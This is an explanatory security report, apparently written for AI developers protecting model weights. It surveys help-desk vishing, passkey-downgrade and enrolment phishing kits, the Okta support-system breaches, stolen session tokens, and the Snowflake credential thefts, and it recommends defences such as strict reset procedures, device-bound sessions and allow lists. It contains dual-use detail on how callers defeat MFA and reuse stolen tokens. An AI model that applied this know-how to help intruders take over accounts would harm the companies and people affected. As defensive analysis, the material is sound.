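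Number matching forces an attacker to contact the employee, which takes time and gives her a chance to become suspicious and report him, but it provides no protection once she believes him.

### MGM and the calls to the help desk

In September 2023, intruders disrupted MGM's hotels and casinos for about ten days. Slot machines, digital room keys and booking systems stopped working. Security researchers linked the break-in to Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young, English-speaking criminals who worked with ALPHV, a ransomware gang that encrypted victims' computers and demanded payment to restore them.

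In the well-known account of the MGM break-in, a caller found an employee on LinkedIn, rang the help desk in that person's name and had access within ten minutes. This account comes from a social media post by vx-underground, a malware archive, which repeated the gang's claims. MGM has not published a detailed account, and the gang may have exaggerated its speed. The method is more certain, because less than two weeks before the break-in Okta had warned that callers were persuading help desks at several American customers to reset every second factor on highly privileged accounts. Okta's security chief later told Reuters that MGM was among five clients that hackers had targeted since August.

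MGM told investors that the attack had reduced its earnings by about $100 million and cost almost $10 million more in fees for advisers and repairs. Most of the loss came from the days when its systems were down. The attackers also took personal details of customers who had dealt with the company before March 2019. An attacker with the same administrator rights at an AI developer might have no reason to shut anything down, so the developer might not discover the attack until much later.

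Two other cases concern the same weakness. Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, stopped taking online orders for about six weeks after an attack in April 2025 and estimated the cost at around £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in through impersonation involving a third party, but the company has not described the conversation. In July 2025, the US household-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack two years earlier. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents gave passwords to a caller and reset second factors without checking who he was, against Clorox's rules, and it seeks $380 million in damages. Cognizant denies responsibility and argues that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service and neglected its own security.

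Small-scale thieves also deceive help-desk staff. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a group that did this to take over employees' accounts and change payroll data.

### ReliaQuest and the managed-device rule

ReliaQuest, which sells security monitoring, warned publicly on 17 August 2026 that the extortion group ShinyHunters was impersonating help desks, legal teams and IT staff. Five days later, callers posing as named members of ReliaQuest's security team tried to direct several employees to a fake sign-in page. ReliaQuest (2026) reported that one employee entered a password and approved the push request on their phone.

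The attackers gained a session on the company's identity dashboard, the page from which employees open their applications. Every attempt to open an application failed because they were not using a ReliaQuest computer. The company then ended the sessions, expired the password and reset all the employee's authentication factors. It found no evidence that the attackers had accessed applications or customer data.

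ShinyHunters presented this as a success. On 23 August it named ReliaQuest on its leak site and posted screenshots that appeared to come from an Okta account there. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026) suggested that the truth might lie between the two versions. But the screenshots show only a session on the dashboard, which ReliaQuest had already admitted. Files from an application would have contradicted the company, and the article mentions none. Still, only ReliaQuest has the logs, and a security firm has strong reasons to play down a breach.

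In most companies, the kind of rule that refused the attackers relies on a private key that management software holds on each company computer, preferably in a protected chip. When somebody opens an application, the identity provider requires the computer to prove that it has the key, and may also check the computer's condition, such as whether its security software is running. Okta's *Threat Intelligence* (2026) blog describes sign-in checks of a computer's running processes and installed programs. If the computer fails, the identity provider does not issue the signed statement that the application needs, even with a correct password and an approved push.

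An attacker can get around the rule by using a trusted computer. The criminals behind Inception, a newer extortion site, reportedly use phone calls to get access to remote-management tools as well as passwords (TechRadar, *Hackers claim major GoDaddy data breach*). An employee who installs such a tool on her work laptop gives the caller control of a computer that passes every check. The rule may also not cover session tokens if an application checks the computer only once and then accepts the token from anywhere.

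Another gap, which is easier to close, is an account-settings page that lets users change their sign-in factors from any computer. An intruder who cannot open any application may still be able to add his own phone or key there and return later. ReliaQuest listed a rapid attempt to enrol a new authenticator among the usual steps of these attacks. The page therefore needs the managed-device rule as much as the cloud console does.

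ReliaQuest's defense worked only after the attackers had signed in as an employee, which they could do because the dashboard accepted push approval. At Cloudflare, three employees also gave away their passwords, but the attackers never got a session. An AI developer would do well to protect its stored weights with both security keys and a managed-device rule, since a key does not protect a session token and the rule does not protect a laptop that someone else controls.

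### O-UNC-053 and the Inception leak site

Okta has tracked one group of callers since March 2026 under the label O-UNC-053. The callers direct employees to fake sign-in pages, collect their passwords, and ask for a code or a push approval. They then copy data from cloud applications and threaten to publish it. The group has used help-desk, support and insurance-claim themes, but since October it has favored legal ones, with web addresses such as `legal-example.com`. Lakshmanan (2026), in *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site*, reported that the group often registers an address a day or less before using it.

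The preparation is more careful than in the 2022 campaign against Twilio and Cloudflare. The web addresses have no email settings because employees receive the link by phone, so it never passes through email filters. Uninvited visitors go straight to the company's genuine sign-in page, so a researcher who tests the address may find nothing wrong. Most of the fake pages copy Okta's, but the one for the carmaker Lucid Motors copied a different identity product. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026) took this as a sign that the callers study each company's sign-in system first.

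Until September, targets appeared on the ShinyHunters leak site one to 28 days after the group registered addresses to attack them. Two alleged ShinyHunters affiliates were arrested that month, and the site went offline. A new site called Inception appeared on 16 November, listing companies for which O-UNC-053 had registered addresses six to 19 days earlier. Okta judged it very likely that the group had changed its brand, but could not tell whether it ran the site itself. Inception denies any connection with ShinyHunters and argues that shared targets and common internet services prove nothing.

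Inception said it had seven victims in its first five days, including PepsiCo and the chipmaker AMD, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that neither Okta nor ReversingLabs, another security company that studied the campaign, had verified the claims or the published data. The method suits an attack on an AI developer. TecnoAndroid's *Inception, la gang del vishing che punta alle credenziali SSO*, an Italian report, lists Anthropic among the dozens of companies whose names the fake addresses imitate, but adds that this does not show that the callers breached or even targeted any of them.

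Okta says the group's kit is not built to get past phishing-resistant sign-in, which includes passkeys and Okta's own FastPass. ReversingLabs also recommended FIDO2 keys and passkeys. Okta's claim matches how origin checks work, but it covers only the group's current tools, and callers have already found other ways to deal with people who own a security key.

### Calls about passkeys

The simplest way around a hardware key is to persuade the employee not to use it. Okta's researchers found a phishing kit, in use since August 2026, that shows hardware-key users a notice that their key may need to be registered again. The user then signs in with a password and a one-time code, and the attacker enrols their own devices and removes the user's. In 2025, attackers on Slack told people to avoid FastPass, and in 2023, text messages asked users to remove their physical keys. Proofpoint achieved the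 same downgrade to a weaker sign-in method with software. A caller can do it with a plausible excuse if the account still accepts codes.

Other callers pretend to help with the move to passkeys. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a kit that imitates Microsoft's set-up pages. The caller tells an employee that she must register a new passkey and sends her to an address such as `example.setpasskey.com`. She enters her password and second factor, and an operator uses them on the real site. The fake site then asks her to save a "recovery key" made of random words and to confirm the last one. The key has no function in Microsoft's system, and Okta thinks this step keeps her busy while the attacker registers his own passkey on her account.

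Microsoft sends her a genuine email about the new passkey, which she has every reason to think is hers. Such an alert would expose most intruders, but here it can make the caller's story more believable. The attacker can also give the passkey a harmless name. Okta reconstructed these steps from the kit's code and had not directly observed a compromised Microsoft account, so part of the sequence is inferred. The timing would help the callers, because since May 2026 Microsoft has let administrators prompt staff to enrol passkeys.

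The security company Arctic Wolf found that callers who offered help with passkeys or MFA most often targeted directors, vice presidents and other executives (Help Net Security, *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*). After signing in to an account, the callers looked up which applications it could open and searched the company's document store page by page. An executive at an AI developer may not need to read the weights, but may well have documents that describe where they are and who can reach them.

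The figures on how common these attacks are come from companies that sell defenses against them. *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* (Geller, 2026) covered an October report in which Okta published data on the frequency of different account takeovers and argued that hackers who use AI still concentrate on identity controls. Earlier in 2026, Okta had said that one in five of the warnings it sent customers in a month concerned phishing addresses containing the word "passkey". That share covers only what Okta detected among its own customers and chose to report. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, found that 36% of its cases between May 2024 and May 2025 began with some form of deception. Its clients are companies that needed outside help, so this figure doesn't represent companies in general either. The descriptions of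 the method deserve more trust than the percentages. Larsen, McLellan and colleagues at Google reported that another extortion group used the same combination of phone calls and captured single sign-on sessions.

### Why recovery sets the real strength of a factor

An attacker can choose how to enter an account. He can attack the normal sign-in, a weaker fallback, the page for adding a factor, or the process for people who have lost theirs. If each has a cost, then

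cost of taking over the account = min(sign-in, fallback, enrolment, recovery)

where min picks the smallest number in the list. A security key raises only the sign-in cost. If the help desk replaces a lost key for anyone who knows an employee number and a date of birth, the account is about as safe as the date of birth.

Recovery is usually the weakest of these because the person asking for it has lost the usual proof of identity. The help desk has to accept something else, and personal facts are the easiest to ask for, but criminals can buy many of them or find them on LinkedIn. The agents' job is also to get colleagues working again, and nearly everyone who calls them is genuine.

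Small error rates add up over many calls. Suppose help-desk agents wrongly grant one in a hundred requests from impostors, and attackers call 50 times, posing as different employees. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Better training may lower the error rate, but attackers can offset this by making more calls.

Some companies let employees reset their own passwords without the help desk. Okta described a group, active since at least June 2026, that looks for this feature. The group calls an employee, clicks "forgot password" on the real sign-in page during the call, and persuades the employee to approve the reset or read out a code. Okta had not seen this group use a fake page, and the employee may never open a link.

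The following table compares the controls against these attacks. The entries follow from how each control works, not from measured success rates.

| Attack | Number matching | Security key, no weaker fallback | Managed-device rule | Strict recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated push requests, as at Uber | Stops it | Stops it | Blocks the applications | No effect |
| Call plus fake page, as at ReliaQuest | No effect | Stops it | Blocks the applications | Stops the attacker from adding his own factor |
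| Call to the help desk, as reported at MGM | No effect | No effect if the desk can replace the key | Blocks the applications, unless the desk also enrols his computer | Stops it |
| "Forgot password" during a call | No effect | Stops it if a reset also needs the key | Blocks the applications | Stops it |

### A reset procedure that holds

The best protection is to reduce the need for resets. Okta points out that the sign-in page needs no "forgot password" link if employees have a spare phishing-resistant factor.

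Some people will still lose all their sign-in methods at once. A help desk can handle these cases by following a fixed series of steps and treating the caller as a possible impostor.

1. The agent ends the call and rings the employee back on the number in the personnel records. This defeats a faked caller ID. It fails if the attacker has taken over the number or changed the record, so the agent should not use a number that somebody changed in recent weeks.
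2. The employee proves her identity live. In an office, she shows her badge to a colleague at the security desk. Remotely, she presents a government identity document and passes a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Okta connects to services of this kind for rare cases. Because video forgery is improving, a remote check should not be the only safeguard.
3. Her manager approves the request after signing in with his own security key. The agent contacts him through the company directory and ignores any number or chat account that the caller supplies. A manager who knows her can also ask whether she has really lost her keys.
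4. For accounts that can reach sensitive systems, the reset takes effect only after a waiting period, perhaps 24 hours. Meanwhile the system notifies her other devices and her manager, and either can cancel. The message should state what somebody requested, from where and through whom, because a bare notice that a factor has changed can fit a caller's story.
5. The agent issues a temporary code that works once, for a few minutes, on a managed device, and only to register a new key. The system ends all old sessions and removes the lost keys.

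Companies will most want to drop the waiting period, because an engineer may lose a day's work. A spare key costs far less than a day of an engineer's time. The company can also restore ordinary access, such as email, sooner and delay only the permissions that lead to the weights.

Administrators of the identity provider need stricter rules, since one of their accounts can reset everyone else's. Help-desk agents should not be able to change these accounts. An administrator who loses her security keys can appear in person, and two other administrators can approve the replacement. The same rules make sense for the few engineers who can read stored weights directly.

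The software has to enforce the sequence. If Clorox's allegations are true, its help desk had verification rules and the agents skipped them. If the reset button stays inactive until the system has recorded the call-back, the identity check and the manager's approval, persuading an agent helps a caller much less. Employees need a similar check on people who claim to be from IT. They can hang up and call the help desk themselves, and some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are testing apps that show customers whether a caller works there.

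## Okta: breaches of an identity provider

A company with a strict help desk can still be exposed through its identity provider's staff and support systems. Okta, which had more than 18,000 customers in 2023, was breached this way twice in less than two years. In January 2022, Lapsus$ took control of a support contractor's computer; a member of the group broke into Uber later that year. In autumn 2023, an intruder copied files from Okta's support system and used them to take over sessions at five customers, including one whose administrator signed in with FIDO2.

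### Lapsus$ and the support contractor

Okta hired some of its customer support engineers through Sitel, an outsourcing company. On 20 January 2022 Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA request that followed, so the attacker could not sign in, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert.

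However, Lapsus$ also had remote control of the engineer's workstation, which was already signed in to Okta's support tools, so the group did not need the engineer's password or second factor. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the group gained this access through social engineering. Okta (2022) compared the attackers to a stranger who sits down at an unattended computer in a coffee shop.

The main support tool gave engineers limited access, which kept the damage small. They could view lists of users and trigger a password or MFA reset, but they could not choose the new password, create users or download customer databases. An attacker who triggered a reset would also have needed access to the user's email account to use it.

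Okta told Sitel about the attack within a day, and Sitel hired investigators, who gave Sitel their report on 10 March. Okta received a summary on 17 March. Customers heard nothing until Lapsus$ published screenshots on 22 March. In *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims*, Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury (2022), at first described the January event as an "unsuccessful attempt" and denied that anyone had breached the service.

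Okta then said that the attack might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total. This figure covered every customer whose account any Sitel engineer had opened between 16 and 21 January, including for ordinary support work. In April Okta cut the number to two, after a forensic firm it had hired found that the attackers had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes. The firm also found that they had failed to change any settings, reset any factors or sign in directly to any Okta account.

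Much of the criticism concerned the delay. The Record's *Okta apologizes for waiting two months to notify customers of Lapsus$ breach* reported that some people doubted Okta would ever have told customers if Lapsus$ had not boasted about the attack. Okta admitted its error in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) and said it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. The criticism still applies even though the final count was only two, because for two months 366 companies did not know they had logs to check, and Okta did not yet know the count would be so low.

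Okta ended its contract with Sitel, took over the management of contractors' computers and further limited what support engineers could see.

### Stolen browser recordings

Okta's support staff often ask customers for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website, to help reproduce a fault. The file can contain the session token of the person who made it. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to these files in Okta's support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the intruder obtained files from 134 customers and used the tokens in them to hijack sessions at five.

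The intruder signed in with a service account, an account meant for a program. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Okta thinks someone probably compromised the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices, but has not shown which.

The password alone was enough because a program cannot answer an MFA prompt. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quoted the journalist Dan Goodin, who argued that Okta should have limited the network addresses from which the account could sign in and regularly changed the account's credentials. An address limit would probably have kept the intruder out, since most of the addresses that Bradbury linked to the attack in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* belonged to commercial VPN services, which hide a user's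 real location.

Customers noticed the breach before Okta did, starting with 1Password, which makes a password manager. On 29 September one of its IT employees received an email about a report on Okta administrators that the employee had not requested. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), the intruder had used the session token from the employee's HAR file to try to open the employee's dashboard, but Okta blocked the attempt. The intruder then changed and activated a connection between 1Password's Okta account and a second identity provider, Google, and requested the list of administrators.

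The connection to Google was the most dangerous step because it would have let anyone who controlled the right Google accounts sign in as 1Password's staff. 1Password recognized the pattern from a known campaign and removed the connection over the weekend. The intruder tried to use it on 2 October and failed.

On the same day, BeyondTrust, which sells access-security software, detected an attack on one of its Okta administrators. The administrator had uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, and within 30 minutes someone was using the administrator's session from an address in Malaysia. BeyondTrust allowed access to Okta's administration console only from managed devices, and this rule blocked the intruder there (BeyondTrust, 2023). But Okta's API, through which programs manage an account, accepted the same session token without applying the rule. The intruder used it to create an account named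 `svc_network_backup`, which looked like one of BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and staff disabled the account before anyone used it.

BeyondTrust told Okta that it suspected a breach on Okta's side. Okta did not at first believe this.

| Date in 2023 | Customers | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 1Password reports suspicious activity | Starts an investigation and suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
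| 2 October | BeyondTrust reports its attack | Meets with both companies several times until 11 October |
| 12–13 October | A third customer reports an attack; BeyondTrust supplies one of the intruder's network addresses | Searches its logs for the address |
| 16–17 October | | Finds the service account, disables it and revokes the tokens in the files it knows about |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an intruder in its Okta account | Discovers that its logs lack the intruder's last hours |
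| 19 October | | Finds more stolen files, revokes their tokens and notifies customers |

Okta disabled the account 18 days after the first report. For 14 of those days, it missed the suspicious downloads because it searched only for events linked to support cases. The intruder had opened files from the general file list, which the support system recorded as a different type of event.

This also misled 1Password. Okta's logs seemed to show that no support engineer had opened the HAR file before the attack, so 1Password ruled out Okta's staff and suspected malware on its own employee's laptop. It could not confirm the real source until 20 October (Canahuati, 2023, *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*). A customer can ask a provider for its logs but is unlikely to know which events are missing.

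An intruder attacked Cloudflare a day after Okta had disabled the service account. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported that the intruder had used a token from a support ticket and compromised two employee accounts. Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. Zaman and colleagues concluded that the intruder still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October, whereas Okta says that access ended on 17 October. The dates probably differ because a copied token keeps working after the thief loses access to the system it came from, and Okta did not revoke the tokens in the last files it found until 19 October.

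On 29 November, Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) expanded the company's account of the breach, disclosing that on the first day the intruder had downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of all users of the support system. Only customers in two government environments, which have a separate support system, were unaffected. Okta's investigators had missed this because they recreated the report with filters on, and only later noticed that the intruder's file was larger. For 99.6% of users, the only contact details in the report were a name and an email address. But many of these users were Okta administrators at their own companies, and a list of administrators is useful to callers who impersonate a help desk. About 6% of Okta's customers, more than 1,000 companies, did not require MFA for administrators.

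### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare had to replace thousands of credentials exposed by the Okta breach in October. It missed one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused. Attackers began to test these credentials on 14 November (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*).

The token let the attackers through Cloudflare's gateway, and one of the service accounts gave them administrator rights over Jira, the company's bug database. They read 36 of about two million tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, and searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token." They also created a normal-looking user account so they could return if Cloudflare disabled the service account. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a tool for controlling a computer remotely. Over the next day they viewed 120 of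 Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the server they controlled. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left its network but assumed they had.

On 23 November the attackers added the service account to an administrator group, and two minutes later the security team received an automated alert. Cloudflare had removed the attackers by the next day. They had also tried and failed to enter Okta and many other systems. Cloudflare attributed this failure to its access rules, firewalls and security keys, and found no evidence that the attackers had reached its AI models. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

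Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and sent equipment from a new data center back to the manufacturers for inspection. The work was the company's highest priority for more than a month. Okta told Dark Reading that it had advised customers on 19 October to replace their credentials, and Cloudflare accepted responsibility for the failure.

Cloudflare believed that a state was behind the attack, based on discussions with industry and governments, but did not publish the evidence. If Cloudflare was right, the state got in with leftover credentials that a criminal could also have used.

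### Why a stolen token works

A session token is usually a long random string that the browser stores in a cookie and sends with each request. The site creates the string after the user signs in and stores a copy with the user's name and an expiry time. When a request arrives, the site looks up the string to find the user's name.

Some sites put the user's name and the expiry time in a signed cookie. They don't need to look anything up, but they also have no stored entry to delete if someone steals the cookie.

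A security key signs before the site creates the session cookie. Its signature proves that the user was at the real site at that moment, but later requests do not involve the private key, so a thief who has the cookie never receives a challenge. BeyondTrust's administrator had signed in with FIDO2, and the stolen cookie still worked. The FIDO2 sign-in did let investigators rule out a relay attack and look for another explanation.

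Support files are an unusual source of stolen tokens, which thieves more often copy with infostealers. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) of Google argued that software alone cannot reliably prevent this kind of theft on any operating system. Most remedies are therefore meant to make stolen tokens less useful.

### Shorter sessions, new prompts and revocation

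The simplest remedy is to let tokens expire sooner. After the breach, Okta introduced default limits for administrators of 12 hours per session and 15 minutes without activity. If a thief copies a token at a random point in a 12-hour session, the token has six hours left on average. A one-hour session reduces this to 30 minutes, but administrators must sign in about eight times a day. Even a one-hour limit would not reliably have stopped the intruder at BeyondTrust, who started within 30 minutes of the upload. The inactivity limit helps if the user has gone home, but a thief can keep a session active by using it.

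A site can also require a new sign-in before a sensitive action. This stopped the intruders at 1Password and BeyondTrust from opening the Okta dashboard, because they had only a token and could not complete a new sign-in. They could still change identity provider settings and create an account, because those actions did not require one. An AI developer could require a touch of the security key before anyone reads a stored model or changes who may read it.

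Okta also began offering customers a rule that ties administrators' sessions to a network. If a session moves to a network with a different autonomous system number, which identifies the network's operator, the administrator has to sign in again. This would have been a serious obstacle for an intruder who used VPN services in other countries, but a more careful attacker can get around it by renting a connection from the victim's own internet provider or sending traffic through the victim's computer. Tying sessions to a single IP address would be stricter, but administrators would have to sign in again whenever their phone or laptop changed networks.

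Revocation ends a session before it expires, but the defender first has to know which session to end, which is why Okta needed two rounds of revocation. Ending the session at the identity provider may leave sessions at individual applications open, so a company that wants to remove an intruder quickly has to know which applications end their sessions when the identity provider does.

### Tokens tied to one device

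Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a draft web standard that Google designed with Microsoft's help. It leaves the ordinary cookie in place but makes the browser prove regularly that it is still on the same computer.

1. When a user signs in, the site asks the browser to register the session. The computer's security chip creates a key pair, and the browser sends the public key to the site.
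2. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a short time, for example ten minutes.
3. When the cookie expires, the browser asks for another and proves that it has the private key. The site checks the proof against the public key and issues the next cookie.

The user does not notice any of this. A thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires but cannot renew it, because the private key never leaves the chip. If cookies lasted ten minutes, those in a HAR file that reached a thief half an hour later would already have expired.

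Ten minutes is still enough time for an attacker to create an account through an API. Malware on the user's computer can also send requests through the browser while the user is signed in, without stealing anything. DBSC does not replace phishing-resistant sign-in. In a relay attack, the attacker's software completes the sign-in on the real site, so the site may tie the session to the attacker's key.

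DBSC became publicly available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026. Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that it was on by default for Google accounts in that browser and administrators could not switch it off. Google reports a significant reduction in session theft but gives no figures. Support on macOS was still rolling out in September. Punto Informatico's *Chrome lega i cookie al dispositivo e blocca i furti di account* said it was unclear when other browsers built on the same code as Chrome would follow.

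Few other websites use Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) so far. Report URI, a web security service, has offered it at every sign-in since 1 September 2026. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) reported that 67.7% of active sessions were tied to a device, and believed the service was one of the first outside Google to do this. Report URI's users are mostly security professionals and developers, so a typical site would probably get a different share. The work took almost four months. Microsoft's web framework, ASP.NET Core, has only experimental server support for DBSC throughout its current version, according to Balliauw (2026) in *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*.

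Okta took part in the trials, but the most important protection for single sign-on (SSO) is still missing. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues described protection across SSO as work in progress. An identity provider could already tie its own session to an engineer's laptop, but the cloud console she opens through it might still issue an ordinary cookie that a thief can use on another machine. Google wants to tie both sessions to the same key.

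Programs that call an API often present an access token instead of a cookie. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, ties each token to a key pair that the program creates. The server that issues the token includes a hash of the public key in it. With every request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the method, the web address, the time and a hash of the token. The API checks that the signature matches the public key hashed in the token, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

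DPoP checks every request, whereas DBSC checks only renewals. But DPoP does not require a security chip, so malware may be able to copy the private key together with the token. Both the issuing server and the API have to support DPoP. It also does not cover browser cookies, so it would not have stopped the intruder who sent BeyondTrust's stolen cookie to Okta's API.

### One sign-in for everything

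The main argument for SSO is that a company can set its sign-in rules in one place. It can require security keys for all its applications at once, see every sign-in in one log and cut off a former employee with a single change. Cloudflare's experience in November 2023 supports this. The attackers could not get into Okta, but they got into Cloudflare's systems with four credentials that never went through an employee's sign-in. Applications with their own passwords can be just as weak, as customers of the data company Snowflake found in 2024.

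The argument against SSO is that an attacker may also need only one success. An attacker with an administrator's session at the identity provider can create accounts or connect a second identity provider, and use these to work towards access to every application. The provider is also an attractive target because it serves so many companies. One compromised service account at Okta exposed files from 134 customers, including security companies that had protected their own accounts well.

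For model weights, the chance that an attacker reaches the system that stores them matters more than the number of applications the attacker could reach. SSO replaces a separate sign-in on the storage system with the identity provider's sign-in, so it lowers that chance if the identity provider is the better protected of the two. It usually is, because few companies maintain a storage system's local accounts as carefully as their central sign-in.

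A developer can also require both. If the two failures are independent,

chance of reaching the weights through sign-in = p × q

If p is 2% and q is 5%, figures chosen only for illustration, the result is 0.1%. But independence is hard to achieve. If the same administrator controls both systems, or the same help desk can reset both, one successful attack may open both. The second check therefore needs its own administrators and recovery procedure. It could be a security key registered directly with the storage system or approval by a second person. This would be too much trouble for most applications, and it gives engineers another way to lock themselves out, but only a few people need direct access to the weights.

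### What a developer can check for itself

Okta's customers could not have prevented the theft from its support system, but several of their decisions affected what the intruder could do next. An AI developer that uses an identity provider can review most of the same decisions without the provider's help.

- Replay a token. A tester signs in as an administrator, copies the session token to an unmanaged computer on another network and tries the console, the API and the storage system. 1Password's security team confirmed in much the same way that a HAR file was enough to take over a session. Any system that accepts the token needs a stricter rule.

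- Collect the provider's logs in a separate system and set up alerts. Useful signs include a session with no sign-in before it, a new administrator, and a new connection to another identity provider. 1Password learned of its intruder from one automatic email, which a more cautious attacker would not have triggered.

- Control what goes to the provider's support staff. Employees can record a fault from an account without administrator rights, remove the tokens from the file and end the session before they upload it. Okta's engineers can act as a customer's user only if the customer's administrator allows it, so this permission can stay off until a case requires it. The customer's log also shows when support staff trigger a reset.

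- Keep a list of every machine credential, with its owner and its last use, and practise replacing all of them. If nobody can say what a credential is for, the developer should disable it. Cloudflare kept four that it believed were unused.

- Ask for early warning in the contract. BeyondTrust waited 17 days for Okta to confirm the breach, and in 2022 customers waited two months. A contract can set a deadline for reporting suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones, and give the customer access to raw logs.

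- Find out whether an administrator of the identity provider can give himself permission to read the weights. He may be able to do so indirectly, by adding his account to a group that the storage system trusts. If he can, anyone who steals his session can do the same, and the storage system needs a check that he cannot change.

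## Snowflake customers: accounts outside single sign-on

In 2024 a group of criminals copied data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud service where companies store and analyze large databases. The group signed in with customers' usernames and passwords, some of which malware had copied more than three years earlier. The accounts required no other proof of identity, so the group did not need to break into Snowflake or an identity provider. A company that requires security keys for single sign-on can still have accounts like these that allow direct sign-in with only a password.

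### The campaign

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, calls the group UNC5537. According to TechTarget, Mandiant's timeline of the attacks begins on 14 April 2024, but the indictment from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Seattle says the conspiracy began by November 2023. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* says the break-ins began in February 2024. Mandiant's date may be that of the earliest sign of the attacks in the logs it examined.

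The method was simple:

1. The attackers took a username and password from data that infostealers had collected, and signed in through Snowflake's website or its command-line program.
2. They ran commands that list what an account may read. In a guide for customers who wanted to search their own logs, Mandiant (2024) noted that several thefts followed a large number of these commands.
3. They gathered the tables they wanted and downloaded them. SecurityWeek reported that they used a reconnaissance tool of their own, which Mandiant calls FrostBite, and DBeaver Ultimate, an ordinary program for managing databases.
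4. They demanded money from the victims and advertised the data on criminal forums.

The Record's *Canadian man pleads guilty to Snowflake hacks that led to 165 breaches* names AT&T, Ticketmaster, Santander, Advance Auto Parts, Neiman Marcus and one of the largest school districts in the United States among the victims. AT&T lost records, but not the content, of the calls and texts of nearly all its cellular customers from May to October 2022. The Justice Department counted billions of stolen records about at least 100 million people across all the victims. The conspirators received more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies lost more than $9.5 million.

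The number of victims is uncertain. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organizations that they were potentially exposed. *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that prosecutors now use the same figure for customers the group compromised, and that the Justice Department's announcement gives both "over 165" and "over 150". The 2024 indictment concerned at least 10 victims.

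Two men have pleaded guilty in connection with the thefts. Connor Riley Moucka, whom Canadian police arrested on 30 October 2024, pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and a related conspiracy. The court set his sentencing for 27 October 2026, and he faced between two and 32 years in prison. Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier who was stationed in South Korea during the campaign, received 70 months in prison on 25 September 2026 and must pay nearly $300,000 to victims, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). He had extorted telecommunications companies and, with others, downloaded data from several large Snowflake customers. John Erin Binns, whom prosecutors charged together with Moucka, was still outside US custody in early August 2026.

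### Three missing controls

Mandiant found three weaknesses in common: the accounts did not use MFA, nobody had changed the passwords after they leaked, and the databases had no network allow list, which is a list of the internet addresses from which a system accepts sign-ins. The attackers depended on all three, so fixing any one would have blocked most of the sign-ins.

Even a weak second factor would probably have blocked these logins. The Twilio attackers could get fresh codes from employees on a fake page, but UNC5537 had only lists of old passwords and no contact with their owners. It was more like the automated bots in Google's 2018 records, which never got past a phone challenge. With MFA on every account, the group would have had to start phishing, which takes more work for each victim and gives each victim a chance to report it.

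TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* reported that some of the passwords dated from November 2020 and still worked in 2024. A forced change every 90 days would have made nearly all of these useless, although an infostealer still on the computer also copies the new password. Changing a password as soon as it turns up in stolen data is better. Mandiant and Snowflake calculated that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had been exposed earlier. The customers, or a company they paid to search criminal markets, might have found many of these passwords before the attackers used them.

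The other fifth of the accounts is not evidence of a different method, since nobody outside the criminal markets can see every sale of stolen credentials. Mandiant's statement that every incident led back to customer credentials covers only the incidents it handled. But the Justice Department, citing court documents, also says the group used stolen login credentials, and neither Mandiant nor the department mentions a flaw in Snowflake's software.

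A network allow list works even if the attacker has the right password, because the database accepts sign-ins only from internet addresses on the list. If the list contains only `203.0.113.10`, the address of the company's gateway, employees at home must first connect to the gateway, and the database refuses an attacker who tries to sign in from a rented server.

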